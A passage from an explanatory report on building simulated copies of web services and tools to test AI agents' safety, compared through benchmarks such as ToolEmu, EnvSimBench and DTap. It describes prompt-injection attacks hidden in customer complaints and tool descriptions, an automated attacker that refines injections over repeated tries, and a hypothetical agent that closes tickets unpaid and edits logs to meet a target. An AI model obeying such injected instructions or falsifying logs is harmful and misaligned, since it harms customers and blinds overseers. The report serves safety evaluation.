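Wu and colleagues write a state as s = (p, σ), where p is the current page and σ holds the values that matter on it, such as the text in a search box or the items in a cart. Each action a has a precondition, pre(s, a), which is 1 if the action is possible in state s and 0 if it isn't. An impossible action can leave the state unchanged. A possible action changes σ or opens another page, according to a fixed rule. In a ticket tracker, for example, p might be the page for one ticket and σ might include "status: open". The action "close"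 would require an open ticket and change its status to closed.

One model proposes the machine, a second checks it (for instance, that an agent can reach every goal from the starting page), and a third revises it until it passes. All three are GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Pro then turns the machine into a website. Because the rules are explicit, an ordinary search program can list paths to each goal and replay them in a browser to check that they work. Wu and colleagues made 29 sites and 11,663 working paths this way. The machines and the sites together cost $109, or about $3.77 per site.

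A complete list of rules would be very useful in a twin, but AutoWebWorld's rules don't come from a real site. The system receives only a theme and the name of a reference site, which mainly guides the visual style. A language model checks whether the pages follow each other as they would on a real site, but it doesn't visit one. AutoWebWorld's sites are therefore synthetic environments whose rules are fully known. A twin builder could use the same format to write down the rules it infers from watching the real tracker, then test each one on the tracker.

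*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), an Apple project, records all the traffic between a browser and a real website and later plays it back without a network connection. Many requests contain values that change with every visit, such as the time or a session code, so these requests never exactly match the recorded ones. An automated process finds these values and ignores them when matching requests. Kar and colleagues kept 15,600 recorded environments in which an agent had completed its task.

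A recording preserves the real pages, including their layout, but it contains only the responses triggered during recording. If an agent closes a ticket that nobody closed during the recording, there is no response to play back. Kar and colleagues therefore had Claude Code generate about 2,800 additional sites for tasks that change something, such as filling in a form. These sites aren't copies of particular originals. They have no server or database and store changes in the browser.

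Both kinds of environment would be useful for testing the refund agent. A recording of the tracker could show whether the agent believes a malicious complaint, because the agent only has to read the page. The recording couldn't show how many people receive the agent's reply, because the real tracker's servers determine the recipients.

### Seventeen connected clones

VeriEnv and Weblica aim for large numbers of sites, while Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MYPCBENCH*, put more work into each one. They used Claude Code to build 17 web applications modelled on products including Gmail, Slack, Jira, Uber and Chase's online bank. Together the clones have 226 database tables and about 42,000 rows of data. All of the data belongs to one fictional user, Michael Scott from the television series *The Office*, who has 1,812 bank transactions and 2,398 emails.

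The clones carry out whole procedures. The bank handles transfers and bill payments, and the restaurant site holds a table while a customer books it. The clones also affect one another. When an agent orders food, the delivery application charges Michael's bank account and sends a confirmation to his inbox. A trip to Philadelphia appears as a booking, two bank charges, a calendar entry, boarding passes, emails and chat messages. Before every task, the system restores a snapshot of the whole virtual machine, so the bank and the inbox return to the same point in time.

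Connections between applications matter for safety because harm often shows up in a different application from the one the agent used. If the refund agent pays a refund twice, the tracker may look normal while the payments service is short of money. Separate clones would not show this harm, even if each was convincing by itself.

Jang and colleagues write that the screens, navigation and supported procedures match those of the real products. At least two of them reviewed each task in the running system to check that the people and records it mentioned existed, that the agent could find the answer, that a judge could verify each criterion from a screenshot, and that the task didn't repeat another. None of these checks compared a clone with its original, and although the clones are deep, nobody has measured how faithful they are.

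For *Fara-1.5*, a Microsoft project, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) recorded people using the kinds of application they wanted to copy. They gave the recordings to a coding agent, which wrote a specification and then a working clone. The first version typically had buttons that did nothing, missing special cases and inconsistent changes of state. After three to five rounds of human review, the clone's visible behaviour matched the recordings. The team built only six environments this way, but their account is good evidence that a coding agent's first attempt needs correction by someone who knows how the application should behave.

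*WebHarbor* (2026) instructs its builder to open the live site in a real browser, try the search, login, account pages and forms, and keep screenshots and page code as evidence. Each record includes the time, time zone and language setting. If the copy and the original differ, these details help someone check whether the builder made a mistake or the site has changed since the visit.

*Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) extends WebHarbor's copies and fills them mainly from public sources, such as sports data from ESPN and questions from Stack Exchange. Its builders label invented details separately, and the judges rely only on the other fields. The shop's builder could do the same, so that no judge relies on a made-up refund limit.

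### Copying a service from its responses

An agent often bypasses a service's screens and sends requests to its API (application programming interface), the set of commands the service accepts from other programs. The refund agent might close a ticket by sending the ticket number and the word "closed". API responses are structured text, so they are easier to copy and compare than web pages.

The simplest method is to record real exchanges with the service and replay the response that best matches each new request, as *MIRAGE* (2026) notes in its review of older testing methods. Some newer systems have a language model write each response when the agent makes a request. The systems relevant here use a language model beforehand to write an ordinary program that computes the responses.

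In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for personal and office applications such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, a workplace platform with chat and calendars. They set up test accounts on the real services, and people wrote valid requests for each tool. The system sent these requests and saved the responses. A language model then varied the requests to provoke errors in four ways: giving a value of the wrong type, leaving out a required field, exceeding a limit, and combining contradictory values. Agents often run into such errors, which documentation rarely covers fully.

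A language model then read the successful and failed exchanges and wrote a Python program for each tool. The program computes

f: (C_current, x) → (C_new, y),

where x is the request, y is the response, and C is the stored data before and after. If an agent asks to add a meeting to a calendar, the program checks that the calendar exists, adds the meeting to the stored data and returns a confirmation in the real service's format. If the calendar doesn't exist, it returns the error that the real service would return.

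Wang and colleagues tested these programs against 50 real exchanges with Lark's 14 tools, 25 successful and 25 failed. A simulated tool could give a different response just because its data lacked the right user or calendar, so they worked out what data each real exchange must have started with, loaded it into the simulator, and sent the same request. They also tested simulators written from the documentation alone.

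| | Written from real exchanges | Written from documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome as the real service | 47 of 50 (94%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Rejected a request that the real service accepted | 2 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Accepted a request that the real service rejected | 1 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

Wrongly rejecting valid requests is the more worrying error because it can hide a real danger. The simulators written from documentation rejected more than half of the valid requests, so an agent tested on them might look safe mainly because little of what it tried succeeded.

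The 94% is encouraging, but it comes from 50 exchanges with only one of the benchmark's 12 personal applications. From sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. It is also unclear from the description of the test whether the model had seen the same 50 exchanges when it wrote the simulators. The test compared responses but not the data stored afterwards, so a tool could pass by replying "ticket closed" while leaving the ticket open.

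Each test exchange started from the correct data, which was the right way to isolate errors in the programs' logic. In a real test run, though, an early mistake stays in the data and can affect everything that follows, so a program that scores well on single requests may still do badly over a whole run. If each request had an independent 94% chance of the right outcome, only 29% of runs with 20 requests would be right throughout. The real share could well be higher, since half of the test exchanges were failures and agents mostly send ordinary requests.

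### StrongDM's clones of Okta, Jira, Slack and Google

StrongDM, which makes software for managing employees' access to computer systems, has built clones of other companies' services to test its own products. Its software has to work with these services, and testing on the real ones is slow and sometimes risky. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* lists clones of Okta (a login service), Jira (a ticket tracker), Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The company uses them to run thousands of test scenarios an hour without hitting the services' request limits.

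Willison (2026) describes the method in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, written after he visited the team in October 2025. As he understood it, the team gave coding agents the full public documentation of a service's API and had them write an imitation as a single program, with a simplified user interface on top. Jay Taylor, who created the clones, added that the team required them to work with the most popular client libraries, which are ready-made code that companies such as Slack publish for connecting to their services. The three-person team had started three months before Willison's visit and already had working clones of about six services.

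StrongDM says that it then compares each clone with the live service "until we stop finding behavioral differences". This is the most direct claim to fidelity from any builder described so far, but it is the company's own account. Neither StrongDM nor Willison gives an error rate, the number of comparisons or a list of the differences found. A team can stop finding differences because none are left or because its comparisons miss the ones that remain.

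*ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' ability and safety in office work, is a more open example of the same approach. Its builders captured requests and responses from real accounts on five services and compared them with the responses of their imitations. They checked that fields had the same names and types, that empty lists had the same form, and that changes had the same side effects. They found and fixed 11 classes of problem before testing any agents. They also logged 65 surprising behaviours of the real services, which suggests that a builder who relied on documentation would miss a lot.

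### A differential test for the ticket tracker

The method behind both projects is differential testing: giving two programs the same inputs and looking for differences in what they do. For a twin, the tester puts the original and the copy in matching states, performs the same actions a₁, …, aₙ in both, and records the observations o₁, …, oₙ from the original and ô₁, …, ôₙ from the twin. The test finds a difference if, at any step t,

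N(oₜ) ≠ N(ôₜ).

N is a cleaning step that removes harmless differences, such as the time of day or automatically assigned ticket numbers. The last few actions should inspect the results, for example by opening the tickets and mailboxes, because the immediate response may not show what changed.

Suppose the shop has a trial workspace on the real tracker and a twin of the tracker that a coding agent built. To find out who gets an email when the refund agent closes several tickets at once, a tester could write the following test.

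1. In both systems, create three tickets from three invented customers, using email addresses that the shop controls. The second customer has copied in a colleague. The third ticket is already closed.
2. Log in with the same permissions as the refund agent.
3. Select all three tickets, close them together with the comment "Refund issued", and leave every other setting at its default.
4. Record the response, the history of each ticket and the contents of every mailbox.
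5. Send the same request again, as an agent might after a connection error, and record everything once more.

The results might look like this:

| | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 2 closed, 1 skipped | 3 closed |
| Emails after the first request | customer 1, customer 2, customer 2's colleague | customer 1, customer 2, customer 3 |
| Further emails after the second request | none | customer 1, customer 2, customer 3 |

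After the first request, the real tracker and the twin each sent three emails. A test that only counted emails would have found no difference, even though the twin sent one to the wrong person and none to the colleague. If the refund agent pasted a customer's bank details into a comment, the real tracker would reveal them to the colleague, but the twin wouldn't, so a test on the twin would miss the leak. The test would also count duplicate emails as the agent's mistake, though the real tracker wouldn't send them.

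The coding agent now has precise faults to repair, and the shop can repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the tracker. It should also vary the test, for example by using 200 tickets, an account with fewer permissions, or a customer who has unsubscribed. If 300 randomly chosen sequences of actions show no difference between the copy and the real tracker, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such sequences would show one. This holds only for sequences chosen the same way. An agent following an attacker's instructions may do things that ordinary users almost never do, so the shop should test those actions separately and more heavily.

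### When one kind of model builds and checks the copy

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* criticizes StrongDM's method as circular. StrongDM's coding agents write the company's software, and a language model estimates how often the software would satisfy a user. If both models have the same weaknesses, they will miss the same faults. The article mainly criticizes this satisfaction score, but the objection applies equally to twins, since a coding agent that misunderstands the tracker may write tests that repeat the misunderstanding.

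Comparing a clone with the original tracker can expose the model's mistaken assumptions, because the original doesn't share them. If the builder thinks that colleagues who are copied in receive no emails, the real tracker will email them anyway, and the comparison will reveal the mistake. StrongDM's clones have this advantage over those in VeriEnv, whose builder checks its work only against old screenshots, and over AutoWebWorld, which uses no original. *MIRAGE* similarly criticises earlier simulated tools because their makers checked only that the responses were plausible and never measured them against a real service.

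But comparing the twin with the original reveals only the mistakes that a test triggers. If a model overlooks the option to copy colleagues on a ticket, it won't test that option, and the comparison will miss the error. A model may also help decide which differences are harmless and can be removed in the cleaning step. If that step ignores the order of emails, for example, it may hide that the twin confirms a refund to the customer before a manager has approved it.

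Developers also can't check a clone against the original for failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause on a live service, so they have to base the clone's behaviour on documentation and guesswork. StrongDM counts the ability to reproduce such failures as an advantage of its clones, but it can't check them against the live service either. The shop, for example, can mass-delete tickets in a trial workspace, but it can't make the vendor's servers fail halfway through to see which tickets remain. This gap affects safety tests more than ordinary product tests because safety tests are often about rare and destructive events.

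The shop can bring in more outside evidence. The vendor's client libraries reflect its programmers' assumptions about how the service responds, though they mostly cover the format of requests and responses. Recordings of staff using the tracker contain sequences of actions that a model might not think of. StrongDM hides the scenarios that test its software from its coding agents, and the shop could hide some of its differential tests in the same way. It could also have a different model write those tests, since in Gym-Anything an auditor from a different model found about two more faults per environment. None of this shows how many comparisons are enough, and according to Stanford Law School's article, no audit method yet exists for software that agents have built and tested against replicas.

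### Terms of service, copyright and personal data

Even when a service can be copied, doing so may infringe copyright. In 2025, lawyers at United Airlines discovered a nearly perfect replica of the airline's website, with the same menus, name and logo. They sent a formal notice claiming that the site violated United's copyrights, according to The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025). Div Garg, whose small company had built the replica to train agents, promptly renamed it "Fly Unified". The notice was United's claim, not a court ruling, so the case doesn't settle how much of a site's design a builder may reproduce.

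Researchers have handled this risk in different ways. Jang and colleagues gave their clones invented names, so that Jira became SprintBoard and Slack became HooliWork. *WebHarbor* tells its builder to collect the original's real images and brand assets. Chae and colleagues recommend copying only sites whose owners have given permission, although their examples include copies of CarMax, CVS and Google Finance. *WebAnything* (2026), another project that reconstructs real sites, lists terms of service, intellectual property, privacy and security as open concerns. New names probably reduce the legal risk, but they make the copy slightly less faithful, because an agent that learned in training how Jira works may not recognise SprintBoard.

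Terms of service can stop a project earlier, while the builder is still observing the original. Many vendors restrict automated access, and a differential test may send thousands of requests. Amazon has sued Perplexity, whose browser lets an AI agent shop in a customer's account. In the lawsuit, quoted by the technology blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon argues that such agents put its customers and its store at risk because they act inside password-protected accounts. The dispute is about shopping, not testing, but it shows that a vendor may object to an agent even when the account's owner has allowed it. The shop should therefore read its contract with the tracker's vendor and ask for written permission to run automated comparisons in a trial workspace.

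Personal data is easier to avoid. Real tickets contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and screenshots of them would go to whichever company runs the coding agent's model. Wang and colleagues used dedicated test accounts and replaced sensitive details such as phone numbers with fake ones. The shop can do the same by filling its trial workspace with invented customers before the builder sees it. To use recordings of its staff at work, the shop must first remove customers' details and check that this hasn't also removed the unusual cases that make the recordings useful.

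## Can a language model play the part of the environment?

To copy the ticket tracker from outside, the shop needs a trial workspace, a large set of recorded requests and probably the vendor's permission. A language model can imitate a service without any of these. When the tested agent calls a tool, a second model receives the call and writes a response that the service might plausibly have given. Setting up a simulated tool like this can take only minutes, and testers avoid the access keys, usage quotas and changing interfaces that, according to *SynthTools* (2025), complicate work with real services. The drawback is that no program keeps track of the simulated service's state.

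### A refund that the model forgot

The simulating model sees a description of the tool, the history of the run and the agent's latest call. In the notation used earlier, a coded service computes a new state from the old state and the action, then derives its response from that. A simulated tool, in its simplest form, stores no state. It draws each response from a probability distribution

oₜ₊₁ ~ q(o | d, hₜ, aₜ),

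where d is the description, hₜ the calls and responses so far, and aₜ the new call. The payments service's balance exists only in the sense that a careful reader could work it out from d and hₜ.

Suppose the shop simulates its payments service this way. For the first call, the model's whole input might be:

- Description: "refund" pays back all or part of a payment, and fails if the amount is more than what remains. "look up" returns the amount paid and the amount refunded.
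- Starting data: payment P-71, £80, paid by card on 3 March, no refunds.
- History: none.
- Call: refund payment P-71, amount £80.

The model writes "refund R-1, payment P-71, amount £80, status succeeded", which is a good response. The agent then works through forty other tickets before the same customer writes again to ask where his money is.

| The agent's call | Simulated response | Response from a program that keeps accounts |
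|---|---|---|
| Refund P-71, £80 | R-1 succeeded | R-1 succeeded |
| (calls about forty other tickets) | | |
| Look up P-71 | paid £80, refunded £0 | paid £80, refunded £80 |
| Refund P-71, £80 | R-2 succeeded | error: nothing left to refund |

The first refund may be missing from the model's input because a developer trimmed the history to save money, or it may still be there and the model failed to use it. Either way, the agent acted carefully by looking up the payment before paying again, but a judge that counts refunds will still mark it down for paying twice.

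The model might also make the opposite error and reject a second refund because of a check for duplicates that the real service doesn't have. A careless agent would then look safe.

### ToolEmu and its false positives

Ruan and colleagues introduced this method for safety testing in 2024 with a system called ToolEmu. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that ToolEmu uses GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools from 36 toolkits in 144 test cases. An evaluation takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in real sandboxes. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, for example by acting on the wrong account or deleting something it shouldn't have.

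Human reviewers confirmed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were real-world risks. Li, Fung and colleagues call the remaining 31.2% a "false positive rate", which is misleading because that term normally means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly flags, not the share of flagged failures that reviewers didn't confirm. If a test flagged 100 of 1,000 runs, 31 of them wrongly, and 900 of the 1,000 were really safe, its false positive rate would be only 3.4%.

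So the figure is less damning than it sounds, but it combines two kinds of error. A flag can be wrong because the simulated tool did something the real one never would, or because the judge misread the run. The figure also doesn't measure how many real failures ToolEmu missed, which is what a company about to deploy an agent most needs to know. If 68.8% of the safest agent's flagged failures were real, its failure rate would be about 16%, plus any failures the test missed.

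ToolEmu is therefore better at finding possible failures than at measuring how often they happen. A person can read each flagged run and throw out the implausible ones, but nobody reads the thousands of runs in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

### Cards, logs and shared state

Later systems give the simulating model more help. In *C-World*, Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,571 working tools from 204 applications and built a simulator, the World Engine, that can stand in for them. The World Engine gives the model three things besides the agent's call.

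The first is a category card, which people write by hand for a group of tools, such as email or calendars. It describes the usual response fields and common errors, with a few examples. A card for payments could list a refund's number, amount and status, and the model could then simulate a payments tool it has no examples of. The World Engine also supplies the tool's schema, a formal list of its inputs and their types, and a session log of the run so far. The card and the schema make a response look right, but only the log records that the model has already refunded P-71.

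Xi and colleagues tested nine agents on the same 50 tasks with real tools and with the World Engine, then ranked the agents by score in each setting. They report a Spearman correlation of 0.883 between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They conclude that the World Engine can reliably replace real services for evaluation.

That conclusion is too strong. The published scores give a correlation of 0.883 when the simulated ranking is compared with the real ranking after the first turn, before a planning model starts to correct the agents. With the final real scores, the same formula gives only 0.60, and two unrelated rankings of nine agents would correlate at least that strongly about one time in ten. GPT-5.2 came third in the simulation but seventh in the final real ranking. The scores also measure how well agents complete tasks, not how much harm they do.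 Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that a simulator measures safety accurately, because it could rank the agents correctly and still make them all look twice as safe as they are.

Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator*, a tool for developers released in 2026, handles state a little differently. The developer writes an empty function with a name, inputs and a short description, and the software sends every call to a model. Tools that use the same data, such as "refund" and "look up", share a label, and the software keeps one state for each label. In the published sample code, this state is a starting description in ordinary English and a list of previous calls. A program also checks that the agent's inputs and the model's response have the right format.

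Keeping the calls outside the model is an improvement, since the first refund can't be lost. But the model still has to read the list and work out the balance. The format check won't catch mistakes in that step, because "refunded £0" is a valid response. Strands Agents describes the shared state as consistent but gives no measurements, and it advises developers to add some tests on live services for critical work.

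*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used ToolSimulator to simulate 30 services with 914 tools for a safety study, including 125 tools for Jira, 57 for Gmail and 23 for the payments company Stripe. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote every response, based on the service's history and the starting state of the scenario. Another part of the system searched for harmless requests that could lead an agent to cause harm across several services, such as by emailing a client a report that should have stayed inside the company.

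The method made this study possible, since nobody could have built 30 faithful clones for it. But the results may depend heavily on one model, Claude Opus 4.8, which designed the scenarios, played all the services and was one of the four agents tested. It caused harm in 7.6% of its 250 scenarios, while the other three did so in 18% to 32%. Claude may be the safest of the four, but the experiment can't rule out that it did better because it had written the environment itself.

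Jung and colleagues read all 192 harmful runs and found no sign that their system had gamed the judges. This doesn't show that Stripe or Gmail would have responded as the simulation did, and the judges relied on the simulated responses and states as evidence of harm. The agents made an average of 23 tool calls per run, which gave the simulator many chances to forget an earlier change, such as a refund.

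### EnvSimBench tests one step at a time

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurately a model can simulate a single step. It uses 167 small coded environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. An agent used the environments' tools while a program recorded the complete state before and after each call. The model being tested receives the state before the call, the call itself and the tool's source code. It has to write the tool's response and list every change to the stored data. A program then applies those changes and checks whether the result exactly matches the state recorded after the call.

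Each example begins from the true state, as in the test of MCP-Persona's programs. This separates how well the model works out what an action changes from how well it remembers what happened earlier.

The main test has 400 examples. Liu and colleagues also made a larger set with 100 examples for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The table gives the percentage of examples in the larger set where a model got the new state completely right.

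| Model | No change | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 5 changes | 7 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 81 | 39 | 30 | 5 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100 | 73 | 38 | 29 | 6 | 19 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 71 | 36 | 27 | 5 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98 | 65 | 37 | 23 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 65 | 36 | 24 | 3 | 16 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99 | 65 | 35 | 27 | 2 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 53 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

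The models almost never invent a change when a tool only reads data, but they do badly when several things have to change together. No model got more than 6% of the five-change examples right. A single refund might easily make five changes, by updating the payment's status, the amount refunded and the shop's balance, and adding a refund record and a log entry.

Accuracy partly recovers at seven changes, so it depends on more than the number of changes. In the main test, the large updates that models got right were mostly repetitive, such as marking ten consecutive dates as unavailable. A model can follow one pattern for all ten dates, but the changes in a refund are all different.

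Apart from DeepSeek-V3.2, the models performed similarly, and letting them reason before answering helped only a little. In the main test, accuracy on calls that change something was 10% to 23% without reasoning and 19% to 25% with it. Newer models may do better, and the seven tested did not include Claude Opus 4.8, which Jung and colleagues used.

Liu and colleagues also examined the models' errors on calls that made three or more changes. When the tool should have added a new record, 68% to 79% of the failed attempts left it out. In a payments service, the missing record could be that of R-1, which a later look-up needs. Models also invented rules. One tool accepted three wildlife sightings, but GPT-5.4, Gemini and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, one of which was 38.75, roughly the latitude of Lisbon. DeepSeek rejected the same sightings as duplicates within a minute of each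 other, although they were more than 11 days apart.

The most serious problem for safety testing is that the response often looks right when the new state is wrong. In the main test, GLM-5 wrote exactly the right response to 90% of calls with five changes, but got the new state right for only 2%. An agent would see "refund succeeded" and carry on even though the balance was wrong, and a tester who read the conversation afterwards wouldn't notice either.

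These numbers may make simulated tools look worse than they are. The test requires an exact match, and about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes involved something like a timestamp, which a model can't know without running the code. In one case, Qwen identified all five changes but got the time wrong by 34 seconds, which would rarely matter in a safety test. About three-quarters of those failures can't be explained this way. The environments were also unfamiliar. A model that knows how Stripe behaves might guess its unwritten rules correctly, and the habit that made models reject valid latitudes could then be useful, but EnvSimBench doesn't test this.

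In other ways, the test is too easy. It gives the model the full state and the source code, but the shop has neither for its payments service. If the shop had the code, it could run the service itself instead of having a model simulate it.

Special training helps somewhat. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on 6,230 examples from other environments. It got 45% of the main test right, compared with 42% for the best of the seven larger models. Its lead reached 10 percentage points on calls with one to four changes, but it got only 2% of calls with five changes right.

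### Coded and simulated tools compared

| | Program written in advance | Model that writes each response |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new tool | someone has to write the program and test it | a description, and perhaps a card for the category |
| Cost of each run | very low | a model call for every tool call |
| Repeatability | same response every time, if the clock and random numbers are fixed | facts and wording can vary |
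| Long runs | changes stay in the database, including mistaken ones | the model has to recover changes from the history |
| Unforeseen actions | an error, or no response | a plausible response, whether or not the real service would give it |

Simulated tools are cheaper to set up than programs, but the saving can be small, and they cost money every time an agent uses them. VeriEnv's coding agent built rough copies of whole websites for $3.60 each. The shop needs 3,000 runs to show that wrong payments are rare. At 23 calls per run, a simulated tool would need about 70,000 model calls, and the shop would have to pay for them again to test the next agent. Simulation is clearly cheaper for a quick look at twenty new tools, but a program soon becomes cheaper for repeated tests of one important service.

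Poor repeatability makes agents harder to compare. If one agent pays twice and another doesn't, the reason may be that the simulator kept track of the refund only in the second agent's run. Saving and replaying the responses would help, but it leaves the same gaps as Weblica's recordings. More runs will average out random variation, but they won't correct a mistake that the simulator makes every time. The provider may also update or withdraw the model, making earlier tests impossible to repeat.

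The best argument for simulated tools is that they can respond to almost anything an agent tries. Agents under attack do unexpected things, and a clone with a missing feature may block an attack that would have worked on the real service. In the shop, a malicious complaint might persuade the agent to change the bank account that receives the day's takings. If the builder of a coded payments service didn't anticipate this, the agent gets an error and the attack fails. A model simulating the service would probably let the change go through, and the shop would learn about the danger.

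The same flexibility produces false alarms. If the agent asks for customers' full card numbers, a simulating model may invent some, although payments services normally keep them hidden. The test would then record a serious leak that could not have happened in the real service. A model can also write a convincing timeout or half-finished refund on request, but, as with StrongDM's clones, it is hard to check against the real service. The simulating model also reads the same malicious complaint as the agent, so the instructions hidden in it may affect both.

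Simulated tools are useful for an early search for dangers, when people can check each suspicious run against the real service's documentation. Tests with them are poor evidence that harm is rare, because that claim depends on all the runs that seemed harmless, and a simulator's errors are hardest to spot in those runs.

### Code for the accounts, a model for the words

Most of the errors in EnvSimBench are in bookkeeping, which ordinary programs do very well. Programs are bad at writing an angry complaint or a manager's hurried reply, which language models do well. In a hybrid, code therefore computes the new state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), and the model turns that state into text but can't change it.

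Several systems divide the work of simulating the environment between ordinary software and a language model. In EnvSimBench, the model decides what changes to make and a program applies them. In ToolSimulator, software stores the calls and checks the format, while the model supplies the facts. OpenAgentSafety relies less on the model, since its file server and code host are real programs and GPT-4o only plays the colleagues.

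For the refund shop, the difficult case is a conversation that changes what the agent may do. Suppose that a £350 refund needs a manager's approval, and the agent asks for it in the staff chat. A hybrid could handle the request like this:

1. The model playing the manager reads its brief and chooses to approve, refuse or ask for more information.
2. A program records the choice, with the ticket number and the amount.
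3. The model writes a chat message that fits the recorded choice.
4. When the agent requests the refund, the program stores it next to the manager's decision and updates the accounts as the real payments service would.

The second step lets the judge compare the refund with the record. Without it, the manager might write "Fine by me, but check with finance", and the judge would have to guess whether the agent had permission. The program shouldn't block an unapproved refund unless the real shop's software would, because the test must let the agent make that mistake. The program can also check any amounts in the manager's message against the accounts before the agent sees them.

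Someone still has to write the program, so a hybrid loses part of simulation's appeal. But a program that records payments, refunds and approvals is small, and the shop can compare it with the real service by differential testing, as it did with the tracker. Differential testing is harder with a model that may respond differently each time.

The program will also receive requests that its builder didn't expect. It could pass these to a simulating model and mark the run from that point on. The shop would then count unmarked runs normally and have a person read the marked ones. If many agents try to change the bank account, somebody should add that feature to the program.

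## How are data, hazards and checks added to a twin?

Suppose the shop has a working twin. The billing code runs in a container, a coding agent has rebuilt the tracker, a small program keeps the payment accounts, and a language model plays the staff. The refund agent has no opportunity to do harm there yet, because the tracker contains no tickets and the accounts no money. To turn this copy into a safety test, someone has to add believable seed data, a situation in which the agent could plausibly do harm, and a judge that detects the harm if it happens. People still do much of this work by hand.

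### Customers, orders and old emails

Seed data determines which mistakes the agent can make. If no two customers share a name, the agent can't refund the wrong Sarah Khan. If every order is under the £200 threshold for manager approval, it never has to decide whether to ask a manager.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of replicated services in which testers can attack an agent. The services are filled with data about imaginary people. A program chooses a set of attributes for a user, such as a job, and writes records that fit them. The user gets suitable emails, chat channels for their role, and a payments account with a balance and transaction history. A setup script loads all of this data before each run.

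This method produces plausible customers, but a twin needs customers like the shop's own. The shop could count how often its real customers share a name, complain twice about one order or ask for money on a different card, and then generate customers with the same frequencies. If the agent pays the wrong person only when two customers share a name, seed data with twice as many such pairs as the real shop will lead to about twice as many wrong payments in the twin.

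### Fifty replicated services

DTap has over 50 environments in 14 domains, including finance, customer service, medicine, law and software development. They include replicas of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce, PayPal and GitHub. Each replica has its own user interface, server program and database. Agents can also use the replicas through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to language models.

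Each tool in a replica has the same name, description, inputs and response format as its counterpart for the real service. Chen and colleagues copied the vendor's official tools where these existed, and otherwise widely used community versions. The PayPal replica can create and look up refunds, handle disputes and send payouts, so a shop that used PayPal could connect its refund agent to the replica with few changes.

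Chen and colleagues argue that this matching lets safety results transfer to the real services. The matching helps because the agent sees the same tool names and formats, but the tools can still behave differently from the originals, as can MCP-Persona's simulators.

Testers can reset a DTap environment to any state, not only its initial one. In the shop, for example, a run could start with forty tickets already closed and a malicious complaint just arriving. The environments run in containers, so testers can do many runs at once.

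### Four kinds of harm

The shop also has to decide what kind of harm it is looking for, because each kind needs something different from the twin.

| Kind of harm | Example in the shop | What the twin needs |
|---|---|---|
| By accident | the agent refunds the wrong Sarah Khan | the original's confusing records, risky shortcuts and side effects |
| At a user's request | a clerk asks for refunds on orders he never returned | users with different permissions, and records of who may approve what |
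| Through prompt injection | a complaint contains hidden instructions | text that outsiders can write and the agent will read, and a tool that can do the damage |
| Pursued by the agent itself | to meet a target, the agent closes tickets without paying and edits the log | an incentive, long runs, oversight that the agent could evade, and a second log that it can't change |

In tests for accidental harm, the twin must also include a safe way to do the task. Otherwise no agent could do it safely, and failing to do so wouldn't show that the agent is unsafe.

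These cases often can't be distinguished from the final state alone. An £80 refund to the wrong person might be a mix-up, a favour to a clerk or the result of a successful attack, and each needs a different remedy. The judge also needs a record of who asked for what and which text the agent had read.

Harm that the agent pursues on its own initiative is the hardest to establish, because a state change doesn't show why the agent acted. But since the twin can be reset, the shop can run the same tickets with and without the target for closed tickets. If the agent edits the log only when it has a target to meet, the target is probably the reason.

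### How DTap makes its attacks

In 1,878 of DTap's tasks, the user asks the agent to do something harmful. Another 1,998 tasks cover injection, in which the user makes an ordinary request and an outsider tries to hijack the agent's work. A further 2,806 tasks contain no attack and measure whether the agent is useful.

The injected instructions can appear in the environment's content, such as an email or a public review, in a tool's description, or in a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job. Some attacks combine these. Chen and colleagues limit attacks on the environment to places that an outsider could realistically write to, such as the comments on a public website. This rules out internal company tickets, but the refund shop's tickets would qualify because customers write them.

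People chose the malicious goals, and a second agent, DTap-Red, looked for ways to achieve them. It planted an attack, let the tested agent work, received the judge's verdict and tried again, up to ten times. In the customer-records domain, its success rate rose from about 37% on the first attempt to over 85% within three attempts. Google also automates injection tests on its own models.

The search matters because obvious attacks reveal few weaknesses. When Chen and colleagues directly told the agents to carry out the malicious goals, nearly all of them refused. A shop that tested its agent with only one crude instruction in a complaint would probably conclude that the agent was safe.

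DTap-Red developed its attacks against a stand-in, mainly GPT-5.1 running in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, rather than searching separately for each agent. Chen and colleagues selected attacks that had worked and replayed them unchanged against the others. Every agent therefore faced the same attacks, but these may work best on agents similar to the stand-in. An attacker who tuned attacks to one of the other agents would probably succeed more often than the published rate for that agent suggests.

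### 16,000 hours and $120,000

Building DTap took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months, and the model use for generating attacks and preparing data cost about $120,000. That is roughly 2.4 hours and $18 for each of its 6,682 tasks, although the hours also include work on the platform itself.

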